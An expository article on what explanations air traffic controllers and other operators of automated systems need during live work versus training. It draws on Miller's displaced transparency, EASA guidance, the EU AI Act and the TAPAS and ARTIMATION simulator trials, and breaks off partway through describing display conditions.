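# What Operators Need Explained During Live Operation and During Training

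## How people supervise automated systems and what explanations are for

Many automated systems work under the supervision of an operator, who no longer does the task by hand. Pilots watch an autopilot fly, and a ship's officers watch a navigation system hold a course. Human-factors researchers call this supervisory control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US committee's review of research written largely with military operations in mind, describes the operator as setting the goals, checking that the system is running normally, and diagnosing and intervening when it is not. To do this, the operator needs some idea of what the system is doing and why, and explanations are one way to provide it. But operators have many different questions about a system, and often very little time for the answers.

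### A controller and a proposed turn

Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft apart either horizontally or vertically. For en-route radar control, the FAA's *Radar Separation*, part of the US regulator's rules for controllers, usually requires at least 5 nautical miles of horizontal separation below 60,000 feet, but allows 3 miles in some lower airspace. Two aircraft closer than that need a safe difference in altitude, commonly 1,000 feet. A conflict is a predicted loss of both margins at once.

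Suppose two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet and 480 knots on routes that cross at right angles. The eastbound aircraft will reach the crossing point slightly ahead of the northbound one. In about six minutes they will pass 3 miles apart. Software warns the controller and proposes turning the northbound aircraft 10 degrees left, so that it goes behind the other. The proposal is an advisory, meaning an action the system recommends and the operator may accept or reject.

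The case is invented, but the software resembles a real prototype from a European research project called TAPAS. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe the prototype in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. It projected each flight ten minutes ahead, recalculated every 30 seconds, and chose from a short list of actions to propose: a turn of 10 or 20 degrees, a small change of altitude or speed, or a direct route to a later point on the flight plan.

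Simple geometry, ignoring the time an aircraft needs to turn, shows roughly how delay reduces the distance between the two aircraft. If the northbound pilot turns at once, the aircraft pass about 9 miles apart. If the controller thinks for three minutes first, they pass about 6 miles apart. After five minutes, the distance falls to about 4 miles, which is below the minimum, so the controller needs a different solution. Yet there are many questions the controller could ask.

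| Question | When the answer is useful |
|---|---|
| Which two aircraft, and how long until they are too close? | Now |
| How close will they pass without the turn, and how close with it? | Now |
| Will the turn send the northbound aircraft towards anyone else? | Now |
| Is the software working from current radar data? | Now |
| When should the aircraft return to its planned route? | Within minutes |
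| Why turn the northbound aircraft, and why left? | Now, if the controller had another plan; otherwise later |
| Why did a similar pair yesterday get a change of altitude instead? | After the shift |
| How far ahead does the software look, and what does it assume about routes? | Last month |
| Which manoeuvres can it propose at all? | Last month |
| What traffic did its developers train it on, and where does it tend to fail? | Last month |

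The urgent questions concern the two aircraft in conflict and the next few minutes. The least urgent questions have the same answers in a classroom as during the conflict, at least until someone changes the software.

"Why left?" is harder to classify. A controller who had already chosen the same turn has little use for the reason. One who had meant to turn the eastbound aircraft might change plans on hearing it, or might simply reject the advisory. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) gave eight licensed controllers a similar scenario, in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. When the proposed solution differed from their own, some controllers wanted to know what the system had taken into account that they had missed. Others saw no point in asking about advice they were going to reject.

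### Situation awareness and mental models

The controller needs situation awareness during those six minutes. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, wrote the standard definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things in the environment, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future.

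In the example, the controller reaches level 1 by noticing both aircraft, their altitudes and their headings. At level 2, the controller understands that they are converging at the same altitude and that this matters. At level 3, the controller anticipates where each will be in six minutes, with and without the turn. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) also uses an air traffic controller to illustrate the levels, and treats accurate projection as the hallmark of a skilled expert. It also describes a feedback loop in which a decision leads to an action, the action changes the environment, and the person has to perceive it again. In the example, the controller's picture of the traffic is out of date once the northbound aircraft turns.

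The National Academies extend situation awareness to the AI system itself, including its status, the information it has, and its current and projected performance. Our controller could understand the traffic perfectly and still not notice that the software is no longer tracking a third aircraft nearby.

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which the person uses to predict what it will do. It is more general than situation awareness. The National Academies treat mental models as relatively static, and situation awareness as something people keep updating within them. For example, knowing that the software looks ten minutes ahead is part of an operator's mental model, while knowing that "these two will pass 3 miles apart" is part of situation awareness.

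The second piece of knowledge affects how the controller interprets both the first and the absence of a warning. If two aircraft will meet in twelve minutes, a ten-minute projection gives no warning. A controller who knows the limit will keep watching them, but one who believes the software checks the whole flight may take the lack of a warning to mean that they are safe. That mistake comes from the controller's mental model and can happen however closely the controller is watching the screen. Training can correct the model well in advance, provided the software stays the same.

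### Workload, trust and reliance

Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person can give. The same advisory may be easy to check with four aircraft in the sector and impossible to check properly with twenty. Reading an explanation adds another task, but several studies reviewed by the National Academies found no increase in perceived workload when displays showed more about the system. Kunze and colleagues (2019), however, found that information about uncertainty did increase it. The kind of information and how it is displayed presumably matter as much as the amount.

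Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, so the controller who issues the proposed turn is relying on the advisory whether or not they trust it.

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances permit. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because engaging it takes too long. It seems equally possible for an operator to rely on an advisory without much trust in it because there is no time to work out anything better. So a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what operators accepted and rejected.

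Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Disuse, the opposite failure, means rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers.

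The aim is therefore calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the system can do. A person can also trust some of a system's functions more than others. A controller may have good reason to trust the software's conflict warnings but doubt its proposed turns, so a single level of trust would be wrong for one or the other.

An explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, so researchers need to measure both. The National Academies cite an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) that measured both. When the experimenters added an intelligent agent's reasoning to its display, participants' correct use of its advice rose by 11% and their correct rejections rose by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by only 2% but correct rejections by a further 14%. If the experimenters had counted only correct use, they would have missed most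 of the benefit of the uncertainty information.

Explanations can also do harm. The National Academies cite research in which explanations increased trust, at the risk of overreliance, even when they gave people no meaningful new information. This may be partly because people judge an explanation by its manner as well as its content. An explanation in fluent controller's language can sound competent even when its reasoning is flawed. A finding that operators like an explanation, or trust the system more after reading it, does not show that they make better decisions.

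### Explanation and transparency

Much of the research uses "transparency" where other work uses "explanation" or "explainability". Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, distinguishes the two. Explainability often looks backward, focuses on why something happened, and is separate from the system's actions and outputs. Transparency is real-time, supports the operator's wider needs for situation awareness, and is part of the operator's existing interface. For example, a countdown to the conflict beside the two aircraft symbols provides transparency, while a page showing after the event how the software compared its options provides explainability.

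The two sides of this division overlap somewhat, since both cover "why" questions. Endsley's own list of what operators need to understand includes why a system is doing what it is doing, along with what it knows about the situation, what it will do next and where its limits lie. The contrast depends more on when and where the explanation appears than on whether it answers "why".

The National Academies make a similar distinction within system transparency. Display transparency provides a real-time understanding of the system's actions as part of situation awareness. Explainability provides, in retrospect, the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation. The committee believes that when time is short, people will base decisions mainly on the display, while explanations will mostly improve the mental models they bring to later situations. This is expert judgement,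 not an experimental result, and the committee calls for research on which information to provide when.

Other papers define transparency and explainability differently. For Fennedy and colleagues, transparency exposes a system's internal processes, and explainability makes its processes and outputs understandable. By these definitions, a tool that shows a controller the workings of a neural network is transparent but not explainable if the controller can't understand them. Valle and colleagues use "transparency" for a system's ability to produce effective explanations through suitable visuals, text or examples. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, proposes that transparency discloses information and explainability clarifies it. For example, "turn left" discloses the system's advice, and adding "because that takes it behind the other aircraft"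 clarifies it. Verhagen also collected published definitions of transparency, explainability, interpretability and understandability, and found that at least one definition of each term amounted to how understandable the system is to people.

Two experiments on "transparency" may have tested different things, such as a table of aircraft and times in one and a diagram of an algorithm in the other, which matters when comparing their results. Here, transparency means how far an operator can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. An explanation is information about why a system produced a result or how it generally produces results. Explanations can add to transparency, but so can information that isn't an explanation, such as a countdown.

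### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one particular result. For the proposed turn, it might be that the northbound aircraft reaches the crossing point second, so a left turn takes it behind the eastbound one with about 9 miles to spare, whereas an equal right turn would still leave them only about 3 miles apart. The comparison with the right turn makes this a contrastive explanation, which explains why one option was chosen over another.

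A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general. For software like the TAPAS prototype, it would cover the ten-minute projection and the menu of manoeuvres. Controllers would also learn that the software normally assumes an aircraft will follow its flight plan, but projects from the actual deviation when the aircraft has left the planned route. The explanation would include the fact that the developers trained the software on 2019 traffic from the Barcelona en-route sectors, which might make a controller elsewhere more careful. Fennedy and colleagues illustrate the difference between global and local explanations with a decision tree, a branching diagram of rules, where the whole tree is a global explanation and a single branch is a local one.

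An instructor can teach the global explanation weeks ahead, but no one can fully prepare the local one because it depends on where the two aircraft are at the time. A controller with a good mental model may still be able to work out much of it. One controller Fennedy and colleagues interviewed expected to do this, and thought the advisory alone might give a clue to the system's intention.

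## What can be explained before, during and after operation

A controller who can work out the reason for a left turn unaided must have learned how to do so earlier. The same fact about the software can therefore be taught weeks before a conflict or shown in a message during it. Online transparency is information that reaches operators while they are working with the running system. Offline transparency is information that reaches them at other times, such as in training, in a briefing before a shift or in a review after one. Researchers and regulators have other names for similar divisions.

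"Offline" describes the operator's situation more than the machine's. When a trainee runs conflict-detection software on recorded traffic, the system is working, but the transparency it provides is offline because no real aircraft depends on the trainee's decisions.

### Moving information to quieter times

In 2018 Christopher Miller, who studies how people work with automation, argued for offline transparency, calling it displaced transparency. Miller accepts the research showing that people usually understand a situation better, and often perform better, when they can see what an automated system is doing and why. But organisations tend to automate work when people have too much of it, and reading about the automation takes attention away from other tasks. A controller with twenty aircraft in the sector who studies the reasons for one proposed turn is neglecting the other aircraft. In some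 work the information can't arrive in time. Miller's examples are military units with jammed radio links and spacecraft so distant that their signals arrive late.

Much of the information operators need is as true the week before the action as during it, so Miller suggests that they learn it when they have attention to spare. Human teams already do this. High-performing teams in critical work often talk less than weaker ones, which Miller attributes partly to what members have learned about each other through training, planning and debriefing. This learning may happen months or years before the action, or weeks to months after it. "Before" extends as far back as the design of the team and its equipment.

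People have a priori transparency when they receive information before the action. Information they receive afterwards gives them a posteriori transparency, which comes too late to prevent a mistake but can help on the next mission. For example, a supervisor might learn from a review that a subordinate tends to hurry. The next time a sensor picks up something ambiguous, the supervisor can guess that the subordinate will move on without stopping to look.

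The studies mentioned earlier, in which fuller displays did not raise perceived workload, make the premise about attention less certain. Miller responds that transparency research has rarely looked at workload in overloaded periods, and has often measured it with coarse questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate their own effort. That criticism is fair, but it also leaves the premise without much direct support. Moving information into training also means that operators have to remember what an instructor said months earlier.

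### Which information can move

Miller applies the idea to the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. An agent here is an automated system that pursues a goal with some independence, such as an uncrewed vehicle. The model lists the information about the agent that an operator needs for each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

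Level 1 covers what is going on and what the agent's goal is, including its purpose, plan, progress and performance. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the agent's actions and the assumptions about its surroundings that the reasoning depends on. Level 3 covers what the operator should expect, including the projected outcome and the agent's limitations, likelihood of error and past record.

Chen and colleagues define transparency as a quality of the interface. Miller thinks this puts too much weight on the screen, which people use mostly during operation. If the aim is for the operator to understand the agent's intentions and reasoning, a planning meeting may work as well as a display. The model's contents can be sorted by time roughly as follows.

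| SAT level | Before the action | During the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is going on | Purpose, goals, planned steps | Progress, current performance | What the agent actually did |
| 2. Why | General method, priorities, standing constraints | Assumptions about present conditions | The reasoning behind one particular action |
| 3. What to expect | Planned outcome, known limits, past record | Revised projection, likelihood of error in this case | How the projection compared with events |

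Every level has an entry in every column, so a designer can't teach level 2 in the classroom and display only levels 1 and 3. When to explain a piece of information depends on whether it is specific to the present case. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues described earlier, the display presented both the agent's reasoning (level 2) and the uncertainty (level 3) during the task, so the experiment can't show how much the participants would have gained by learning some of this information beforehand.

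### A reconnaissance mission with a shared plan

Miller's main example is a military reconnaissance mission that a supervisor plans together with a subordinate, which could be a human crew or an automated aircraft. The aircraft will spend the first hour flying to the search area and the second hour searching. Both sides agree in advance on what happens at the two-hour mark. If the search has found a target, the aircraft will monitor it for another hour. Otherwise it will fly on to the exit point.

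The supervisor can now infer a good deal from very little. The times below fill in Miller's example.

| Time since start | Message received | What the supervisor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | None | The aircraft is on its way in, and roughly where it is. It is going there in order to search. The search will start at 1:00. |
| 1:30 | "Target found" | At 2:00 the aircraft will stay and monitor the target. |
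| 2:10 | "Monitoring" | The search found a target, even if the supervisor missed the earlier report. |
| 2:30 | "Fuel leak" | The monitoring will have to stop. The supervisor also knows approximately where the aircraft is and how much range it needs to get home. |

At 0:45 the supervisor has information at all three SAT levels without having received any messages. Someone who had not seen the plan would need separate reports of what the aircraft was doing, why, and what it would do next. Knowing the plan also lets the supervisor work out from a report of "headwind" that the search may start late, rather than learning only about the weather. So when both sides share a plan, live messages can be limited to current status, or even to departures from the plan.

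Misunderstandings also become easier to find. A supervisor who asks "Why are you monitoring?" doesn't know about the target, so the answer can be two words long. Miller links this to model reconciliation, the idea that people need an explanation only where their mental model differs from the other party's reasoning.

The saving depends on the plan still being valid. Miller acknowledges that everything the supervisor infers at 0:45 could be wrong if the mission has gone astray and no message can get through. From silence alone, the supervisor can't tell whether the aircraft is on schedule or its radio has failed. Occasional short confirmations would distinguish the two, and Miller allows for them as useful redundancy.

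An air traffic controller and the software have no agreed timeline for dealing with the conflict between the two airliners, because nobody planned it. They can share something closer to a policy in advance: how far ahead the software looks, which manoeuvres it can propose, and how it chooses between them. A policy allows weaker predictions than a plan does. A controller who knows that the software can propose a turn of 10 or 20 degrees still doesn't know which one is coming, so the advisory has to name the turn and its effect. It doesn't need to list the possible manoeuvres, because the controller already knows them.

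Miller drew four predictions from the argument:

- Teammates whose mental models match will need less time, effort and communication to reach the same level of situation awareness.
- Moving information to before or after the action will improve situation awareness and reduce workload, even when communication is limited or the person is busy.
- Teammates who have aligned their models beforehand will make more accurate inferences in situations that nobody anticipated.
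- Reviews after one mission will help people to predict their teammates' behaviour in later ones.

None of these had been tested in an experiment when Miller published them. Miller proposed a simple laboratory test in which a person sends a robot to fetch a medical kit from one of several rooms, and the experimenter controls the false beliefs each holds about where the kits are. The nearest figure Miller cites comes from an earlier analysis in which a robot predicted a human's plans and adjusted its own. The robot's decisions improved by 44% to 75%, measured by how well they avoided conflicts over resources. This result concerns a machine's model of a person, so it is not evidence that people will supervise a machine better if they learn about it in advance.

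Miller also left open how much preparation is worthwhile. A team that plans for everything will spend time on events that never happen, and the sensible amount must lie somewhere between that and no planning, depending on the work.

### The European regulator's version

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides explanations by time in its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, Issue 02 (2024). The document sets out what the agency expects to require from companies seeking approval for machine-learning systems. It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing".

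EASA first divides explainability by audience. Operational explainability is for end users such as pilots and controllers, who want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has done. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who want to trace how inputs lead to outputs, uncover bias in the training data and find the conditions in which the model performs poorly. For example, a map of which pixels in a camera image most affected a neural network's output might help an engineer fix a landing system, but it would be of little use to a pilot on final approach.

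The need for operational explainability also depends on how much the system does. At Level 1A, where AI only enhances the information an operator already uses, EASA requires nothing beyond existing design rules. Explanations become necessary at Level 1B, where the system helps the operator choose. The proposed turn is at Level 1B because the controller decides and then gives the instruction to the pilot. If the software could issue the turn itself under the controller's oversight, it would be at Level 2. Operational explainability no longer applies at Level 3B because there is no end user.

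Within operational explainability, EASA distinguishes the period before operation from the period during it. Latent explainability belongs to the period before operation. Users learn in training how a system works, which helps them interpret its actions later and "compute their own explanation" on the system's behalf. For example, a controller who would have solved the conflict with a turn of 5 degrees may wonder why the software proposed 10. A controller who remembers that the menu contains only turns of 10 and 20 degrees can explain the choice without asking the system. EASA adds that users could also learn before operation how their own airline or organisation has customised the system.

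This is close to Miller's a priori transparency, although EASA puts more emphasis on what the user does with the knowledge. The user infers the explanation and may get it wrong, and the screen won't necessarily show the mistake.

Two objectives deal with timing. Under EXP-15, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should define when an explanation will be available, taking into account how time-critical the situation is, what the user needs and how the operation will be affected. Under EXP-16, users should be able to request an explanation, or more detail about one, when they need it. This gives them some means of correcting the default timing if the applicant has chosen it poorly.

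EASA then gives guidance for the moments around a single decision or action:

- Before the action, the user should receive information if the outcome will affect the conduct of the operation. If a system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, the crew should know first, because the extra drag will change how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also avoids startling people.
- During the action, the user should receive strategic information, meaning information with a long-term effect on the operation. The more an action concerns short-term tactics, the more EASA wants the information to come beforehand.
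- After the action, an explanation may appear because the user asks for it or because the designer has scheduled it then. It can also help to reinforce trust and bring the user's situation awareness up to date.

Time pressure is one reason to give explanations afterwards. According to EASA, in a time-critical situation "there will be no need or benefit for the end ..." in receiving an explanation in real time. This is the strongest published statement of the case against explaining during live work, but EASA cites no experiment to support it.

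Taken literally, EASA's guidance rules out any explanation in time-critical situations, which goes too far. The guidance does not define how short a time counts as time-critical. Nobody can use a reason with five seconds left to avoid a collision, but a controller who has six minutes and was about to turn the other aircraft might well use a short one, such as "right turn conflicts with third aircraft". EASA's guidance on the level of detail also calls for concise explanations in time-critical situations, so the more defensible reading is that lengthy reasons should wait.

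The statement also does not excuse designers from providing warnings. Under Objective EXP-19, users should receive timely information about unsafe operating conditions so that they can correct those conditions. Under EXP-18, users should be trained to respond when monitoring shows that the system is outside the conditions it was designed for, or that confidence in its output is low. Together, the objectives illustrate the division by time, because users learn in training what a warning means and how to respond, and the live display then only has to show that the warning applies.

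Miller and EASA use "after" differently, which can mislead anyone who reads them together. Miller usually means after the mission, while EASA's timing guidance means after one action, which could be in the middle of a shift. EASA also uses "a priori" for an explanation of the machine-learning model as a whole (a global explanation) and "a posteriori" for an explanation of one output (a local explanation). These two terms don't refer to when the explanation is given, so a controller could ask for an a priori explanation at the end of the day.

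### Where the aviation rules stand

Issue 02 is not binding, and EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first set that anticipates future requirements. The paper can still affect a company, because EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the consultation was due to close in February 2026. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) described a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work include the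 rules on air traffic management and controller licensing. The licensing rules matter here because latent explainability depends on what controllers have to learn.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, invited comments until 12 August, and presented it as the last concept paper in its current AI plan (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 automation and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, it also keeps the distinction between operational and development explainability. The wording of EXP-15 and EXP-16 above comes from Issue 02, and the final Issue 03 could number or phrase these objectives differently.

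EASA (2026) still described both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, so its statement about time-critical situations is, for now, advice to designers. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives 2024 to 2027 as the period for this stage of the agency's work.

### The same division in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not use the categories of online and offline transparency, but the requirements in four of its articles can be sorted into them. Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which people acquire mostly before they use a system. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it properly. It also requires instructions for use that cover the system's capabilities,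 accuracy and known limits. An operator would read those instructions in advance but interpret the output during operation.

Article 14, on human oversight, lists the two kinds together. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on it. Training can teach most of this. They must also be able to notice anomalies, interpret a particular output, override it and stop the system, all of which depend on what they can see at the time. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system in use and to keep its logs for later.

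None of the four articles specifies when an explanation should appear during live operation. A provider could comply with a good manual and a sparse display, or the reverse, as long as the overseer could actually do what Article 14 lists. EASA's timing objectives are more specific than the Act.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would soften this to taking measures to support the development of that literacy. The Council's representative committed in May to approving this text, and Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026.

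Most of the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, the rules for standalone high-risk systems will now apply no later than 2 December 2027. The Act lists these systems by use, such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity. An operator in a water company's control room may therefore have to wait until late 2027 for a legal right to adequate training in overseeing such a system, unless other law already requires that training.

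The Act applies to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take account of the requirements for high-risk AI. Those requirements include Articles 13 and 14 but not Articles 4 and 26, which are in other parts of the Act. A duty to train controllers on a new AI tool is therefore more likely to come from aviation law, perhaps through the licensing rules that EASA plans to amend.

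### Audience and timing are separate questions

In 2025, researchers at Delft University of Technology distinguished operational transparency, which serves people who use a system, from engineering transparency, which serves people who build or check it. EASA's two kinds of explainability follow a similar division.

Both operational and engineering transparency can be needed online or offline. A controller who asks after the shift why yesterday's pair got a change of altitude is an operator in an offline setting, while an engineer who watches a new system during its first week of service may need technical data as it runs. Some facts are also relevant to both audiences. For example, an engineer chose the ten-minute limit on the projection, but controllers need to know it too. The audience mostly affects the language and amount of technical detail in an explanation, and when to give it depends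 on how much time the person has.

Whether an explanation is given online or offline does not determine how long the operator has to consider it. Suppose a supervisor at the same control centre is planning tomorrow's shifts. Software forecasts the traffic and proposes splitting one busy sector in two between 14:00 and 16:00, which would require another controller. The supervisor has all afternoon to accept or reject the proposal, but any explanation of it still counts as online transparency because this is real work with a running system.

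If the controller of the two airliners spent three minutes reading, they would lose a good part of the separation that the turn could achieve. The supervisor in the planning office could spend three minutes with almost no loss, comparing the proposal with two alternatives, looking up how accurate last week's forecasts were and asking what happens if a thunderstorm closes a route. EASA allows richer explanations when the situation is not critical and the user's workload is low, so such detailed questions about how the system reached its result can be answered during operation, although a simple split between operation and training would assign them to training.

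Planning also complicates Miller's version, because "before" and "during" only make sense in relation to a particular person's decision. When a supervisor approves dividing a sector for tomorrow's traffic, the reason for dividing it is a live explanation for the supervisor, even though it comes before the traffic and so looks like a priori transparency. For the controllers who arrive the next day, the same reason is a briefing.

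Time can also be short offline. A controller who gets a two-minute briefing on a software change before taking over a busy position has less time than the supervisor.

The two labels are still useful for a first sort, as long as nobody takes "online" to mean "urgent". The table gives planning its own column for this reason. A designer has to ask how long the operator has to decide, and whether the answer depends on the case. Even under time pressure, a brief reason may be worth showing if it could change the decision.

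| Question | Training and briefing | Planning hours or days ahead | Live action with little time | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the system's goal? | Its general aims and priorities | The aim of this plan | Any change of aim | Whether it achieved the aim |
| What is it doing? | Its usual steps | The options under comparison | Current status and departures from the plan | A record of what it did |
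| Why this option? | Its general method, and what it can't propose | A full comparison with the alternatives | A brief reason, if it could change the decision | The detailed reasoning |
| What will happen next? | Typical results | Forecasts under different conditions | The effect of accepting or rejecting the advice | How the forecast compared with events |
| When might it be wrong? | Known limits and past errors | Assumptions that may not hold tomorrow | A warning that it is outside its limits | Errors that call for new training or a software change |

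## How air traffic controllers used explanations in simulator trials

EASA cites no experiment for its view that explanations have no benefit in time-critical situations, but several research teams have tried explanations on air traffic controllers in simulators. The TAPAS project, whose conflict software resembles the software in the example of the two airliners, gave AI tools to people in two jobs, one dealing with the next day's traffic and the other with the next ten minutes. The participants were operational staff of ENAIRE, which provides air traffic control in Spain.

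### The two tasks in TAPAS

The first job was flow management. Every sector of airspace has a declared capacity, and flow managers look a day ahead for hotspots, where more flights are scheduled to enter a sector than it can handle. The TAPAS software counted a hotspot once demand passed 110% of capacity, so a sector with a capacity of 40 flights an hour would be a hotspot at 45. The software could then delay flights on the ground or limit their altitude to keep them out of the sector.

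According to Valle and colleagues, the software chose delays by simulating 24 hours of traffic in ten-minute steps, treating each flight as a separate decision-maker. At every step, a flight could add up to ten minutes to its own delay, within a set maximum. A deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error how good each option is likely to be, chose how much to add.

People can't read the reasons for a decision directly from such a network, so the team trained a decision tree to imitate it. For any flight at any step, the flow manager could look up which factors favoured the chosen delay and which would have favoured a different one. These explanations were only as accurate as the tree's imitation of the network. They appeared on a second screen, along with demand charts, comparisons between scenarios and the state of the solution at every step of the calculation.

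The team built no explanation component for the second job, resolving conflicts between aircraft, because they expected controllers to have little time for one. Instead, they gave controllers a table listing each conflict's aircraft and their altitudes, the separation minimum they would breach, its start, peak and end times, and any earlier instruction that had caused it. Red bars showed a severity score that combined the loss of separation with the aircraft's closing speed. Another table ranked possible instructions by how likely each was to resolve the conflict.

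The team tried both tools at three levels of automation. These levels come from the European plan for modernising air traffic management and differ from EASA's levels. At levels 1 and 2, the system gives increasing support, but a person initiates every action. In the flow trial, level 1 resembled present-day work, and at level 2 the flow manager decided whether to implement the software's solution. At level 3, the system implements its own decisions and the person monitors it, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

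Flow managers and controllers took part in separate three-day simulations. The flow managers spent the first day learning the tools and the next two using them on traffic from the busiest days of 2019 around Madrid. Several months later, controllers handled conflicts in two of Madrid's high-altitude sectors, one sector at a time. A stand-in pilot answered their instructions, but the controllers worked without the planning colleague who normally assists them. In the flow trial, researchers watched over the participants' shoulders, gave them questionnaires and interviewed them afterwards. The team based its conclusions from both trials on these three methods.

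### What the users read and what they skipped

The flow managers found the tools useful but thought the second screen showed too much information. They gave the example of the record of how the algorithm had reached its solution at each step. They said they would not consult this record during operations, but it would probably be useful in training and certification.

They did want other information that the screen didn't give them. The tree explained one flight's delay at a time, but flow managers think about sectors, so they asked for the effect on each sector and for totals such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They also liked being able to trace such a total down to individual flights. Some of their concerns were about the system's rules, such as having to accept all or none of a solution that could cover several hotspots. They also wanted assurance that the software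 didn't favour one airline or country over another.

The conflict controllers quickly understood the table and said they would probably not need all of it. They would mainly keep the following:

- the identities of the aircraft in conflict
- the time until the conflict
- the separation at the closest point
- the best solution
- the point at which the aircraft should return to its flight plan, or an alert when it gets there

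For the two airliners converging at 35,000 feet, that would be two flight numbers, "6 minutes", "3 miles", "left 10 degrees" and a place to rejoin the route, with no reason given for the software's choice of a left turn. The controllers also preferred to see one solution by default, with the option to look for others.

The controllers didn't always agree with the software's priorities, but they tended to accept a proposal that worked even when they would have solved the conflict differently. Most said that with so little time, extra information would not necessarily have added to what they understood from experience. The table was on a second screen at first, and the controllers found it very useful when the team moved it onto the radar display, because they didn't want to look away from the traffic.

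Valle and colleagues concluded from the two trials that users needed and appreciated explanations during training, but that once they understood the approach, they "did not really interrogate this information further". This is roughly what one would expect if training had given them what EASA calls latent explainability.

Urgency alone can't explain why detail was skipped, because the flow managers skipped it too, and they were planning for the following day. They may have been busy during the exercise, but they had no converging aircraft to deal with. The design of the explanations may also have been a reason. The flow managers found access to some of them "somehow obscure", and the tree gave information about flights when they were asking about sectors. It is therefore hard to tell how much they skipped because they had learned enough to do without explanations, and how much because these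 particular ones were not worth opening.

This important finding also needs better documentation. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or how often they opened an explanation on the first or third day. The conflict controllers had no decision tree to consult, so the evidence about explanations of the algorithm must come mostly from the flow trial. Three days is also too short to show whether users would return to the explanations later, for example after a bad proposal in their second month.

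### Whether the explanations built trust

After the flow trial, SESAR JU, the European partnership that funded TAPAS, announced that the results helped confirm explainability as a key element in developing trust. After both trials, however, Valle and colleagues concluded that users needed trust in the system more than they needed explanations. In their view, trust comes from continued use, especially in training, and from seeing a solution's effect before deciding on it.

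In *Explainability and Trust*, a set of slides presenting the project's conclusions, Cordero says that trust matters more to the operator than explanations, but that it has to develop beforehand, through explanations given mainly in certification and training.

These accounts disagree about how much explanations contribute to trust. A trainee who spends two days studying the software's reasons also spends them watching it solve problems, and either experience could produce the trust. TAPAS had no comparison group that practised without explanations. The flow managers' experience with CASA, an algorithm they already use to allocate delays, suggests that good performance can sometimes be enough. They trust it because it resolves the imbalances, even though they can't see how it works.

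### Three displays for the same advice

ARTIMATION, another European project, came closer to a controlled comparison. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*) showed 21 participants the same kind of conflict advice with different amounts of explanation. The participants must have been 11 experts and 10 students, as listed in the methods section. These numbers are reversed in the abstract, but they match the preferences counted in the interviews and the figures in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on the same project. Seven experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to leave for their first control centres.

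The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate was a set of flight paths for all the aircraft involved. The algorithm scored candidates on how long any conflict lasted, how long the paths were and how many times they changed direction. It kept mostly the best ones, combined and altered them, and scored them again.

Participants saw the result in one of three forms:

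- The solution-only display, which the researchers called the black box, drew the proposed paths with the turns in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added the other paths the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and conflicting ones in red, so that a controller could see how long a turn could wait.
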